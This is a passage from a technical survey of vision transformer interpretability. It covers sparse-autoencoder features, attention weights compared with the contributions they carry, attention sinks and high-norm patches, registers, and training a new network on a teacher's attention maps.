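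These changes are persuasive because they are specific. A random disturbance could also change the prediction, but it would be unlikely to change it to the species that differs in just the right colour. However, the examples are hand-picked, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such tests fail. The classifier also uses only the class token, so a change to the patches at layer 11 can affect the prediction only through the last layer's attention. The experiment therefore tests the patch feature and that attention together.

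Stevens and colleagues ran similar tests on DINOv2 with a classifier that labels each patch. Suppressing a "sand" feature in all patches changed the sand labels to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels mostly unchanged. They take this as a sign that the features are functionally independent. But setting a feature to zero has no effect on a patch where it is already zero, so sparsity may explain much of the stability. Suppressing a "car" feature in another picture also removed a van, which suggests that "car" was too narrow a label for the feature.

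SAEs also allow comparisons between models. In CLIP, Stevens and colleagues found one feature that responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, and others that responded to symbols of Brazil or Germany. They found nothing comparable in DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and suggest that CLIP learns these concepts from the captions it is trained on. The features found in CLIP are stronger evidence than the failure to find them in DINOv2, since an SAE may not recover every feature a model has.

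Whole images are not always enough to label a feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that features in early layers often respond to only a few patches, or even one, so it displays the patches instead. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports that changes to patch features often have no direct connection to the model's output, so it also trains SAEs on the class token and uses gradients to find the patch features that support each class-token feature.

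### How features develop during training

Most of these studies examine finished models, but in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features through 300 rounds of training on ImageNet. They used a small ViT with 12 layers and vectors of 192 numbers. They trained their SAEs only on the class token, explaining that patch vectors can contain information about the whole image, which makes their features difficult to interpret as local.

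To recognise a feature at another layer or stage of training, Järve and colleagues compared how strongly it responded to each of 50,000 images. Two features count as similar if their responses rank the images in a similar order. They measured similarity in two ways and kept the higher value. One was to apply the original SAE to the other layer's vectors. The other was to train a new SAE on those vectors and find the best match among its features. They used these similarities to calculate the average layer at which a feature was detectable, and said the feature had migrated if this average moved by more than one layer.

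Features migrated mostly towards earlier layers, and mostly early in training. In the regions with the most movement, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. Migration towards deeper layers never involved more than about 4% of the features. The deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than the early ones.

The features also became more specific. Of those the researchers classified, 70 of 825 (8%) responded mainly to a single class after the first round of training, compared with 461 of 1,406 (33%) at the end. Whether a feature was specific to a class had no noticeable relation to how it migrated.

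The study followed one network per dataset, and it measured where a feature can be detected, which is not necessarily where the network computes it. The features alone also can't show why a feature appears in the class token at an earlier layer. Attention may now deliver the information sooner, or the layers may transform it into a recognisable form sooner.

### A feature's location and its source

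Järve and colleagues' reason for avoiding patches applies to every method in this section. *SAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a ViT for medical images, points out that an influential patch in the last layer is not necessarily in the same position as the evidence.

How common this is depends on the feature. Ro, Choi and Kim (*Beyond Semantics*, 2026) tested it in CLIP by cutting two overlapping crops from the same picture, shifted by one patch in each direction. For a 14 by 14 grid, the crops share 169 patches with identical pixels but different positions and slightly different surroundings. If a feature depends on the local pixels, it should respond to the same patches in both crops. They measured how far each feature's activity moved between the crops, as a fraction of the shared area's diagonal. If all the activity moved from one patch to another six patches away, the score would be 6/(13√2),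 or about 0.33.

Most features in CLIP's last layer had low scores, but separate groups had high ones. Ro and colleagues interpret features with low scores as local and those with high scores as global. This works for features with a concentrated response, but a feature that is equally active everywhere, like the one for shopping carts, would also score close to zero. The test therefore probably misses some global features. The patches whose activity moved most included those with unusually large vectors, which tend to lose their local content.

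Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tried to find the source of a feature directly. They traced an SAE feature's value at one patch back through the network and gave each input patch a share of the responsibility for it. One feature in CLIP, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, so someone labelling it from that patch would have seen only floor. The trace led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature responded only when pills appeared together with a frowning face.

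They checked the traces by starting with a blank image and inserting patches in order of importance. The feature's value recovered faster when the order came from the trace than when it came from the feature's own activity. This was true even of features that seemed local, although the difference was smaller. Blank images with a few patches are unlike anything the model normally processes, but both orders were tested on such images.

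Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features whose location didn't match their source were rare before the ninth layer and most common in layer 22 of 24, at about 14%. They acknowledge that judging a match is subjective. If the figure is roughly right, location is a usable guide for most features even in late layers, and the exceptions are largely abstract features. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) describes an abstract feature in layer 22 that stands for "three". Its most active patches looked arbitrary, but the traces led to three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

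The most successful tracing method in both studies uses the attention weights to divide responsibility in each attention step. A method that uses only gradients performed nearly as well, but the gradients also pass through the attention steps. Neither method can work from the patch vector alone, because the vector does not record where its terms came from.

Rerunning the computation can recover those terms. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) split a model's final representation into a separate contribution for each input token of each head. They caution that these tokens are not patches of the original image. Tracing a contribution in the tenth layer back to the image therefore means repeating the analysis for each of the nine earlier layers.

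## Why a large attention weight can move little information

In the invented example with three source tokens, the contributions have lengths of 0.07, 0.20 and 0.30, in the reverse order of their attention weights. The example shows that a token with a large attention weight can contribute little information, but not how much this matters in trained networks. Researchers have measured that, mostly in language models.

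### The length of each contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed using this length in place of the weight. For one head, the size of token j's contribution to token i is then

‖A_ij u_j‖ = A_ij ‖u_j‖

where ‖u_j‖ is the length of the projected value. The measure has a concrete meaning. Replacing u_j with zero and leaving all the weights alone would change the head's output by a vector of exactly this length.

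They tried the measure on BERT, a language model whose layers have the same dimensions as those of ViT-B/16 and whose tokens can also all attend to one another. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the lengths of a head's projected values typically varied by about 22% around their average. With variation of that size, a token with a much larger attention weight than another would rarely contribute less.

Earlier studies had found that many heads in BERT give very large weights to separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage, although changing these weights barely affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that a separator's projected value tended to be short where its weight was large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The short value largely cancels the large weight, so a head can put most of its weight on a separator and add very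 little to the receiving token.

Rarer words also had longer projected values (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). BERT thus reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter projected values, an effect that would not appear in an attention map. The study doesn't show whether ViTs do the same with common patches, such as plain sky.

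The researchers also compared weights and contributions with word alignments made by people, using a model that translates German into English. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with the weights and 25.0% with the contributions. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. Including the content reduces the error, but the choice of layer matters far more. Agreement with human alignments is only indirect evidence about what the model uses.

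### Contributions that cancel

Length ignores direction, and two long contributions that point in opposite directions can leave almost nothing. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) therefore measure how much of the output each token supplies in the output's own direction. With o_i for the head's output at token i, they define

c_ij = (o_i · A_ij u_j) / ‖o_i‖² = A_ij × (‖u_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, u_j)

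The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The contribution weights of all the source tokens add up to 1. In the small example, the output was (0.27, 0.30), which gives the following values.

| Source token | Attention weight | Length of contribution | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
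| 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Contribution weights can be negative or greater than 1, unlike ordinary shares. If one token contributes (0.3, 0) and another (−0.2, 0), the output is (0.1, 0) and the contribution weights are 3 and −2. The weights still add up to 1, but their magnitudes grow without limit as the output shrinks. A second version of the measure uses the combined output of all the heads in the layer as o_i, which makes contributions from different heads comparable.

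Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each head, they ranked the tokens by their average score over all the positions that could attend to them. They set the projected values of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. In a second run, they did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens. If the ranking is good, prediction should get much worse in the first run and only slightly worse in the second.

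On mathematical word problems, the contribution weights (without their signs) gave the best ranking for all four models, and the plain attention weights gave the worst. Multiplying the weights by length helped, and accounting for direction helped most. The results on web text were similar. With a single ranking for all layers instead of one per layer, contribution weights kept their advantage in most conditions.

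Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded attention sinks from their main test. In these models the first token is usually a sink. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse at once. They count this against attention weights, which rank tokens without meaning highest. But a token is important by the test's own logic if removing it breaks the model. The experiment therefore supports using contribution weights to rank tokens with content, but it doesn't settle how to judge a large weight on a sink.

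Another of their experiments also showed this gap. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the first token received 0.708 of the attention weight on average but supplied only 0.142 of the output. (The paper reports the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, which may be a copying error.) That small contribution still mattered, because the model's predictions became steadily worse as they shrank the first token's projected value towards zero.

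In their explanation, the projected values of ordinary tokens share a weak common direction, and the value of the first token, the sink, points slightly against it. The sink can therefore cancel part of the combined contribution of many ordinary tokens with small weights. Suppose the ordinary tokens average to a vector of length 1, the sink's vector has length 0.3 and the cosine between them is −0.2. The output is shortest, at about 0.27, when the sink receives 88% of the weight, compared with 0.30 when it receives 100%.

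They also fitted the contribution weights from their components to find out which factor matters most. For tokens other than the first, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variance, weight times length for 58%, and weight times cosine for 83%. Because the contribution weight is defined from these components, the figures show which components vary but can't be used to confirm that the measure is right.

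A large weight also reduces what the other tokens contribute, because the weights in a row add up to 1. Neither measure captures this effect. If token 1 in the small example were left out of the softmax, tokens 2 and 3 would have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the output would be (0.67, 1.00) instead of (0.27, 0.30). Token 1 contributes very little itself, but its large weight cuts the contribution of the other two to less than a third of what it would otherwise be. Setting token 1's projected value to zero would not show this effect, because the weights would stay the same.

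### Different weights with the same output

So far we have taken the weights as given and asked how much content they move. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) raised the more basic problem that many different sets of weights can produce the same output.

If three tokens have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their projected values, the attention weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an average of 2. The output and the projected values are therefore not enough to work out which weights the head used. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the output does determine them.

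1. The row has 197 weights. Adding a change r_j to each weight leaves the output the same if Σ_j r_j u_j = 0.
2. The head computes every u_j from a value of 64 numbers, so the vectors u_j span at most 64 dimensions. The condition therefore amounts to at most 64 independent equations.
3. The new weights must still add up to 1, which adds the equation Σ_j r_j = 0.
4. With 197 unknowns and at most 65 equations, at least 197 − 64 − 1 = 132 independent changes remain.
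5. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. A sufficiently small change in any of these directions thus keeps every weight positive.

The result depends on the number of tokens. ViT-B/32 has only 50 tokens for a 224-pixel image, so a row of attention weights has no free directions as long as the projected values are linearly independent. ViT-B/16 has 577 tokens for a 384-pixel image, and each row has at least 512 free directions. The number of free directions doesn't determine how far the weights can move along them. If nearly all of a row's weight is on one token, the possible changes may be tiny.

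Brunner and colleagues proposed a correction called effective attention, which removes the part of each row that has no effect on the output. In the example with the values 1, 2 and 3, both sets of weights become roughly (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These still give an output of 2, but they add up to only 0.86, and in other cases some are negative. In BERT, the large weights on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared after the correction, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring lengths. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

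Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that produces the observed output, so one can calculate it from the output and the projected values without the attention map. It therefore loses information about which of the equivalent sets of weights the head used.

That choice still matters, because two sets of weights that are equivalent for one image may not be equivalent for another. If the second value in the example changes from 2 to 3 and the weights stay fixed, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) gives 2.6 and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) gives 2.2. The weights describe how sensitive the output is to each token's content. An analyst can't infer this sensitivity from a single output, but one with access to the network doesn't need to, because the network computes the weights explicitly. The argument does rule out the claim that a head could have produced its output only with the weights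 it used.

### Whether the network could produce the alternatives

A head can't produce every possible table of weights, because it computes them from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that Brunner and colleagues did not account for this limit. With queries and keys of 64 numbers, the table of scores has a rank of at most 64, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most 64 of them. Taking logarithms of an alternative attention map recovers its scores, up to a constant for each row, and those scores may need a rank above 64.

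To test this, they trained a single-layer transformer to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They then sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each one, constructed 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights that left the head's output unchanged. Every alternative required scores of a rank higher than 64, which the head could not have produced.

However, random draws would probably miss the alternative weights that a head can produce, even if there are many. For 197 tokens, a table of scores with rank 64 has about 21,000 degrees of freedom, while keeping the outputs of all the tokens fixed imposes 197 × 64 = 12,608 equations. This suggests that a head could produce many alternatives for a single image. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights prone to non-uniqueness. Their more thorough remedy is to change the architecture by giving each head values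 as long as the token vectors, which made the weights identifiable for reviews of up to about 380 tokens.

A network also uses the same parameters for every input, so finding alternative attention weights for one image at a time gives little evidence about whether a trained model could attend differently in general and still make the same predictions. That question was central to an earlier dispute about language models.

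### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models with an older architecture than the transformer. Each used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for every word. A single attention step averaged these vectors, and a final layer made the prediction from the average. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes in hospital records, answering questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

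They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, or how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. On IMDB reviews, the attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving words out. On a task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, both correlations were below 0.15.

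Replacing the BiLSTM with a layer that processed each word separately raised the correlation with the gradient to about 0.65 on both tasks. This comparison is probably the most relevant to images, because a BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention step, much as the earlier layers of a ViT do between patches.

In a second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of a trained model. For one negative review, the model gave most of its attention to the word "waste". They found other weights that concentrated on "was" and produced practically the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random often changed the predictions very little. They concluded that highlighting the words with large weights does not explain a prediction.

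In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights separately for each text. This gives a lot of freedom to find alternatives when about 180 weights feed into a single yes-or-no score. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one wrong.

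They first tested whether the models needed attention at all by retraining them with equal weights for all words. On two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01, so altering the weights there proves nothing about attention. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the original model from eight random starting points. For some diabetes records, the weights differed considerably between runs, even though no one had tried to manipulate them.

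Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original model's predictions on all texts while using attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They found such models for the yes-or-no tasks, but the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. To compare the two kinds of weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple network that processes each word on its own and averages the results using weights supplied from outside. The table gives this network's F1 scores.

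| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned by itself, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter that is useful outside the model. The adversary's weights did just as well on the anaemia task, so Jain and Wallace's objection stands for that task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the trained adversary to question answering and inference between sentences, but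 the method failed to produce different weights for those tasks.

The two sides partly tested different claims. Jain and Wallace showed that a large weight on a word doesn't imply that the prediction depended on that word. The reply showed that the weights are far from arbitrary, a weaker claim that is compatible with the first.

These figures don't carry over to ViTs, because they come from models with one attention step and one set of weights, right before the prediction. The nearest equivalent in ViT-B/16 is the class token's attention in the last layer, which has 12 rows of weights, one per head. ImageNet classification also has 1,000 possible answers instead of two, which may leave less room to change the weights without changing the prediction. Anyone who explains a ViT's prediction with its attention weights should still check that the prediction gets worse when the weights are made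 equal, and that the weights don't vary arbitrarily between training runs.

### Beyond a single attention step

Within one attention step, the attention weights and projected values together describe the transfer of information better than either does alone. This conclusion comes from tests on text, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone claim only that their measure applies to ViTs in principle. But a head computes its output with the same formula for text and images, so an attention map that leaves out the projected values is incomplete for images too.

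Even a perfect account of what attention moves between tokens would not measure a patch's influence on the prediction. Adding (0.27, 0.30) to the residual stream changes a token at (40, 30) much less, relative to its size, than a token at (0.4, 0.3). The MLP and later layers can then amplify a small contribution or suppress a large one, and later layers may not use the information at all.

Jeanneret and colleagues avoid these complications in the Hindered Transformer by stopping the patches from exchanging information and keeping the class token out of the MLPs, which would mix the patches' contributions together. Both changes are needed to make the final class token a sum of one vector per patch and layer, so that applying the classifier to each vector gives that patch's share of the class score.

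## High-norm patches that distort both attention maps and features

Many trained ViTs stop using some patches to represent their own part of the image and keep information about the whole image there instead. In a photograph of an aircraft, for example, the attention map may have a bright spot on an empty patch of sky, and that patch's vector may contain features that respond to aircraft. Because the map and the features seem to confirm each other, an analyst could wrongly conclude that the network has found something important in the sky.

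### Patches that lose their own content

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, came across such patches because DINOv2 did poorly at finding objects without labels, while the older DINO excelled at it. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a norm (length) between 0 and 100 after the last layer. But 2.37% of them, or about six patches in a 16 by 16 grid, had a norm above 150 and were roughly ten times as long as ordinary vectors. DINO had no such outliers. In DINOv2, the class token attended heavily to them, and they tended to lie near the border of the image, on patches that looked much like their neighbours.

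In that model, the outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Among DINOv2 models, only the three largest sizes had them. But Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the study on more models and found outliers even in small versions of DeiT-III, a classifier trained with labels, and of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

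To find out what the outliers contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patch vectors. They trained some to recover local information, either the patch's position or its pixels, and others to classify the whole image from one randomly chosen patch.

| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, correct | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels, error (lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
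| ImageNet class, correct | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft type, correct | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model, correct | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm patches hold less information about their own content than other patches do, and more about the whole image. The difference is small on ImageNet but much larger on aircraft and cars, where a background patch is useless for classification unless its vector holds details from elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network learns to recognise patches with redundant content and reuses their vectors to store, process and retrieve global information.

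The evidence that outliers lose local content is a little weaker than the table suggests. A single position probe served all patches, and only about 2% of them were outliers, so errors on their unusual vectors had little effect on its training. Position was also a poor test for some models in the replication. In the base-size OpenCLIP, the probe located 6.8% of ordinary patches correctly and 8.2% of outliers, so there was hardly any position information to lose. Pixel reconstruction separated the two groups more clearly, with a much larger error for outliers in all four plain ViTs.

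By contrast, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that in Swin, which restricts attention to small windows, high-norm patches reconstructed their own pixels slightly better than ordinary ones did.

### How a patch becomes an attention sink

A high-norm patch usually acts as an attention sink, receiving a large share of the attention weight from many other tokens. This depends more on the direction of the patch's vector than on its length, because each layer normalises the vectors before computing queries and keys. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) cites earlier findings that sinks have extreme values in a few coordinates and that their keys act as a bias. Those coordinates still dominate the vector after normalisation, so its key can match the queries of almost every token.

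*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao et al., 2025) traces the process through CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers and 256 patches. The paper numbers layers from zero.

1. In layers 9 and 10, several patches have slightly larger vectors than the rest. Their projected values tend to point against one another's vectors, so attention between them shrinks the competitors. The MLPs amplify the differences.
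2. In layers 11 and 12, two or three patches per image come out far ahead and take a large share of the attention of all tokens.
3. From layer 13 on, these patches stay large and the suppression stops. Their projected values are now much smaller than average.

The researchers also masked the strongest sink and reran layers 9 to 13. Another patch then grew large and became a sink in its place. When they masked that one too, another replaced it, and the replacements appeared in a roughly fixed order. They call these reserves artifact tokens. The experiment fits the idea that patches compete to become sinks and the winners suppress the others. It doesn't test the suppression directly, because masking a patch removes all its other effects along with any suppression.

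Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the cause of the outliers in the MLPs. In the base-size OpenCLIP, outliers appeared right after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token's strong attention to single patches followed. Fewer than ten of the MLP's neurons were consistently very active on the outliers. The researchers took a small set of such neurons, copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. This moved both the outlier and the attention to the chosen patch, whereas changing random neurons had little effect. The same method could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart.

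The two accounts are compatible, since attention could influence which patch becomes an outlier while a few neurons raise its norm. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the role of the attention layers.

Moving outliers also gives better evidence about local content than a probe does. CLIP often misclassifies an object when another object's name is written on it, and did so in 50.5% of the test images. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image itself (7.6%). Turning a patch into an outlier therefore makes its content almost unusable for the rest of the network.

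These neurons can also mislead feature analysis. They determine where outliers appear and don't detect any particular image content. Someone who collected the photographs that activate them most would probably find plain backgrounds and might label the neurons "sky" or "wall".

### What other tokens take from a sink

The probes show that a high-norm patch contains global information, but not that other tokens retrieve it. The patch's projected value may be close to zero, as with BERT's separator tokens, in which case attention transfers almost no information from the patch to other tokens.

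*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two mechanisms that look identical on an attention map. In a no-op, a head has nothing useful to add for some tokens, but its attention weights must still sum to 1, so it places them on a token whose projected value is near zero. In a broadcast, the sink token's value has ordinary length, and every token that attends to it receives roughly the same vector.

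They found both in the largest DINOv2 model. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. Deeper layers had sinks with value vectors of normal length, and all tokens there received nearly identical updates. The class token is the main sink in the early layers, while patches are the main sinks later.

Interventions supported the distinction between no-op and broadcast sinks. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero hardly changed the final patch vectors, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value did change them. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution changed them noticeably.

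Storage and retrieval therefore fits the deep broadcast sinks better than the no-op sinks. Even a broadcast sink may not distribute information about the particular image, because the vector it shares could be similar for every image. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the extreme activations in ViTs as fairly stable across inputs and compares them to bias terms.

A sink with an empty value can still affect the result by taking attention weight away from other tokens. When Lu and colleagues replaced the sinks in CLIP's final layers with nearby ordinary patches, the share of captions for which the model ranked the right picture first rose from 35.3% to 37.5%. In these late layers, the sinks seem to limit how much the class token collects from informative patches.

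### Registers

Darcet and colleagues give the network somewhere else to keep this information by adding a few extra tokens, called registers. These start as the same learned vectors for every image. The model processes them in every layer and discards them at the end. Four registers increase the computation by less than 2%.

Training with even a single register removed the high-norm patches and the bright spots in the attention maps. The large norms moved to the registers, along with the global information. In a model with one register, a probe on the register identified aircraft types with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the same kind of model without registers. The ordinary patches hardly changed. A probe recovered the position of 66.3% of them in the model without registers and 65.8% in the model with registers.

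Jiang and colleagues achieve much the same without retraining. They append an empty token to a trained model and redirect the outlier neurons to it. The table gives their results for the large DINOv2. The segmentation score is the overlap between predicted and true regions on the ADE20k dataset. The object discovery score is the share of correct localisations by LOST, a method that works without labels, on VOC 2007.

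| Version of DINOv2 | ImageNet | Segmentation | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3% | 48.2 | 32.2 |
| Registers from training | 86.7% | 49.1 | 56.2 |
| Register added afterwards | 86.3% | 49.1 | 53.8 |

Registers barely affect classification and help a little with segmentation. They help much more with object discovery, which depends directly on clean maps of patch similarity. OpenCLIP is an exception. Its object discovery score fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with trained registers in Darcet and colleagues' experiment, and an added register left it practically unchanged. Darcet and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the no-op mechanism. They ran LOST on OpenCLIP's value vectors, but the outliers are clearly visible only in the queries and keys.

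The network still needs the outliers, or something that serves the same function. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the responsible neurons in OpenCLIP without providing a register, its accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink again among the registers of DINOv2, and concluded that registers relocate the computation rather than remove it. This affects how to read the cleaner maps, because a picture of the class token's attention normally leaves out the registers. If they receive 60% of the weight, the picture shows only how the other 40% is distributed.

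Cleaner attention maps are also not always more accurate. Jiang and colleagues turned the class token's attention into outlines of the main object. For DINOv2, the average overlap with the true outline was 38.3 without registers, 38.9 with an added register and 33.9 with trained registers, although the trained version labelled more pixels correctly. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the quality of a model's attention maps does not predict whether a new network can learn from them.

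### Global information without large norms

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) argues that large norms are only a symptom. The researchers compared each final patch vector with the class token and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside a box around the object. For a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, that patch was inside the box in 42.7% of images, and adding registers lowered this slightly, to 41.5%. A convolutional network, tested with its averaged features in place of the class token, reached 68.4%. DINO, which has no high-norm patches, reached only 45.3%.

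They think this happens because image-level labels don't show where the object is, and global attention lets the network spread information about the object over the plentiful background. Restricting all attention to small windows in a smaller ViT raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

This seems to conflict with Schaffer and colleagues' finding that the object scores higher than the background in nearly all images for a standard classifier. But Schaffer and colleagues used the classifier's own directions and compared averages, while Shi and colleagues used similarity to the class token and looked at a single patch. The models may also differ in training. The background bias probably depends a good deal on how one measures it.

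Two further proposals change how tokens interact. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, noticed that the normalisation before attention already separates the class token from the patches. They gave each type of token its own normalisation parameters in every layer, and its own query, key and value matrices in the first third of the network. In the large DINOv2, the average segmentation score rose from 64.5 to 66.6, with 8% more parameters and no extra computation. ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.2%.

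That baseline already included another remedy for high norms, so the gain must come from something else. The change also raised the ADE20k score of models with registers from 45.6 to 47.5. Registers alone had made no difference to that score in these training runs. The large DeiT-III did not benefit from separate processing.

Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, replaced the softmax with a function called entmax-1.5. For scores z_i, it gives the weights

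A_i = (max(z_i − τ, 0) / 2)²

and chooses the threshold τ so that they sum to 1. A token with a score below τ gets a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while entmax-1.5 gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Su trained a small DINO model in four versions.

| Version of DINO | ImageNet | Segmentation (VOC) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.50% | 42.80 |
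| Four registers | 70.03% | 44.34 |
| Separate processing | 70.04% | 46.22 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06% | 48.78 |

Entmax improved results on two other segmentation datasets by about 2 points and 1 point. Su states that the study covers one small model and did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the ranking is tentative. Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers in DINO, so this study tests patch features in general rather than a cure for high norms. Entmax's exact zeros would still be convenient for an analyst, because a head moves nothing between two tokens when the weight between them is zero, however large the content.

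### Checking a bright spot

The simplest check is to plot the norms of the patch vectors over many images, before the final normalisation, and look for a separate group with very high norms. The cutoff has to come from this plot, because a fixed percentage labels some patches as outliers even when no separate group exists. Baxevanakis and colleagues labelled the top 2% as outliers in every model, including the smallest DINOv2, which has no such group.

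Next, one can compare the patch norms with the attention map. *SinkPruner* (2026) shows examples in which spikes in the class token's attention coincide with high-norm patches, mostly in repetitive regions. Such a match suggests a sink, but an ordinary norm doesn't rule one out. In the large DINOv2 model, Baxevanakis and colleagues found a dominant bright spot on a patch with an ordinary norm. In such cases, it helps to check whether patches across the image attend to that same patch, and to measure the length of its projected value vector.

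A probe that reconstructs pixels can test whether a patch's features hold local content. If the probe works on ordinary patches but fails on the suspicious one, a label such as "aircraft" at that position probably describes the image as a whole. Training the probe on enough high-norm patches avoids the imbalance in the original experiment. Covering patches in the input image is also useful, because it shows whether the network needs their pixels. When Shi and colleagues covered the half of the patches whose vectors were most similar to the class token, which summarises the image, accuracy didn't fall.

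Finally, one can compare the map with that of a model with registers. A model trained with registers is a separate network, so other differences may also change the map. Adding a register to the already trained model gives a fairer comparison because it keeps the original parameters. If the high-attention spot moves to the register and the prediction stays the same, the spot was not evidence that the patch itself mattered.

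## Training a new network with only the attention maps of an old one

The studies discussed so far examined or changed the attention maps of a trained network. Li and colleagues instead used the maps of a trained ViT to train a new one. Their experiment is the strongest evidence that the attention weights matter in their own right.

A ViT usually learns to classify images better if it has already trained on another task. Most researchers attribute this to the features it learned there, but Li and colleagues suspected that the benefit might come from learning how to route information between patches. Fine-tuning, the usual way to reuse a pre-trained network, can't separate the two explanations because it continues training from all the old parameters. Li and colleagues therefore transferred only the attention maps from the pre-trained network (the teacher) to a new network that starts with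 random parameters (the student).

### Copying and distilling

In Attention Copy, the student never computes attention weights of its own.

1. The teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, processes an image and computes the attention map of every head.
2. The student processes the same image and uses the teacher's map in the matching head and layer.
3. The student computes everything else itself, and training adjusts its parameters so that it predicts the right class.

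With T for the teacher's map, a head of the student computes

output_i = Σ_j T_ij u_j

where the projected values u_j come entirely from the student. The maps differ from image to image, so the teacher also has to run whenever the student classifies a new picture. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat Attention Copy as a scientific probe more than a practical method.

In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own map S, and an extra term in the training loss pushes S towards the teacher's map. For each row, this term is the cross-entropy

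H_i = −Σ_j T_ij log S_ij

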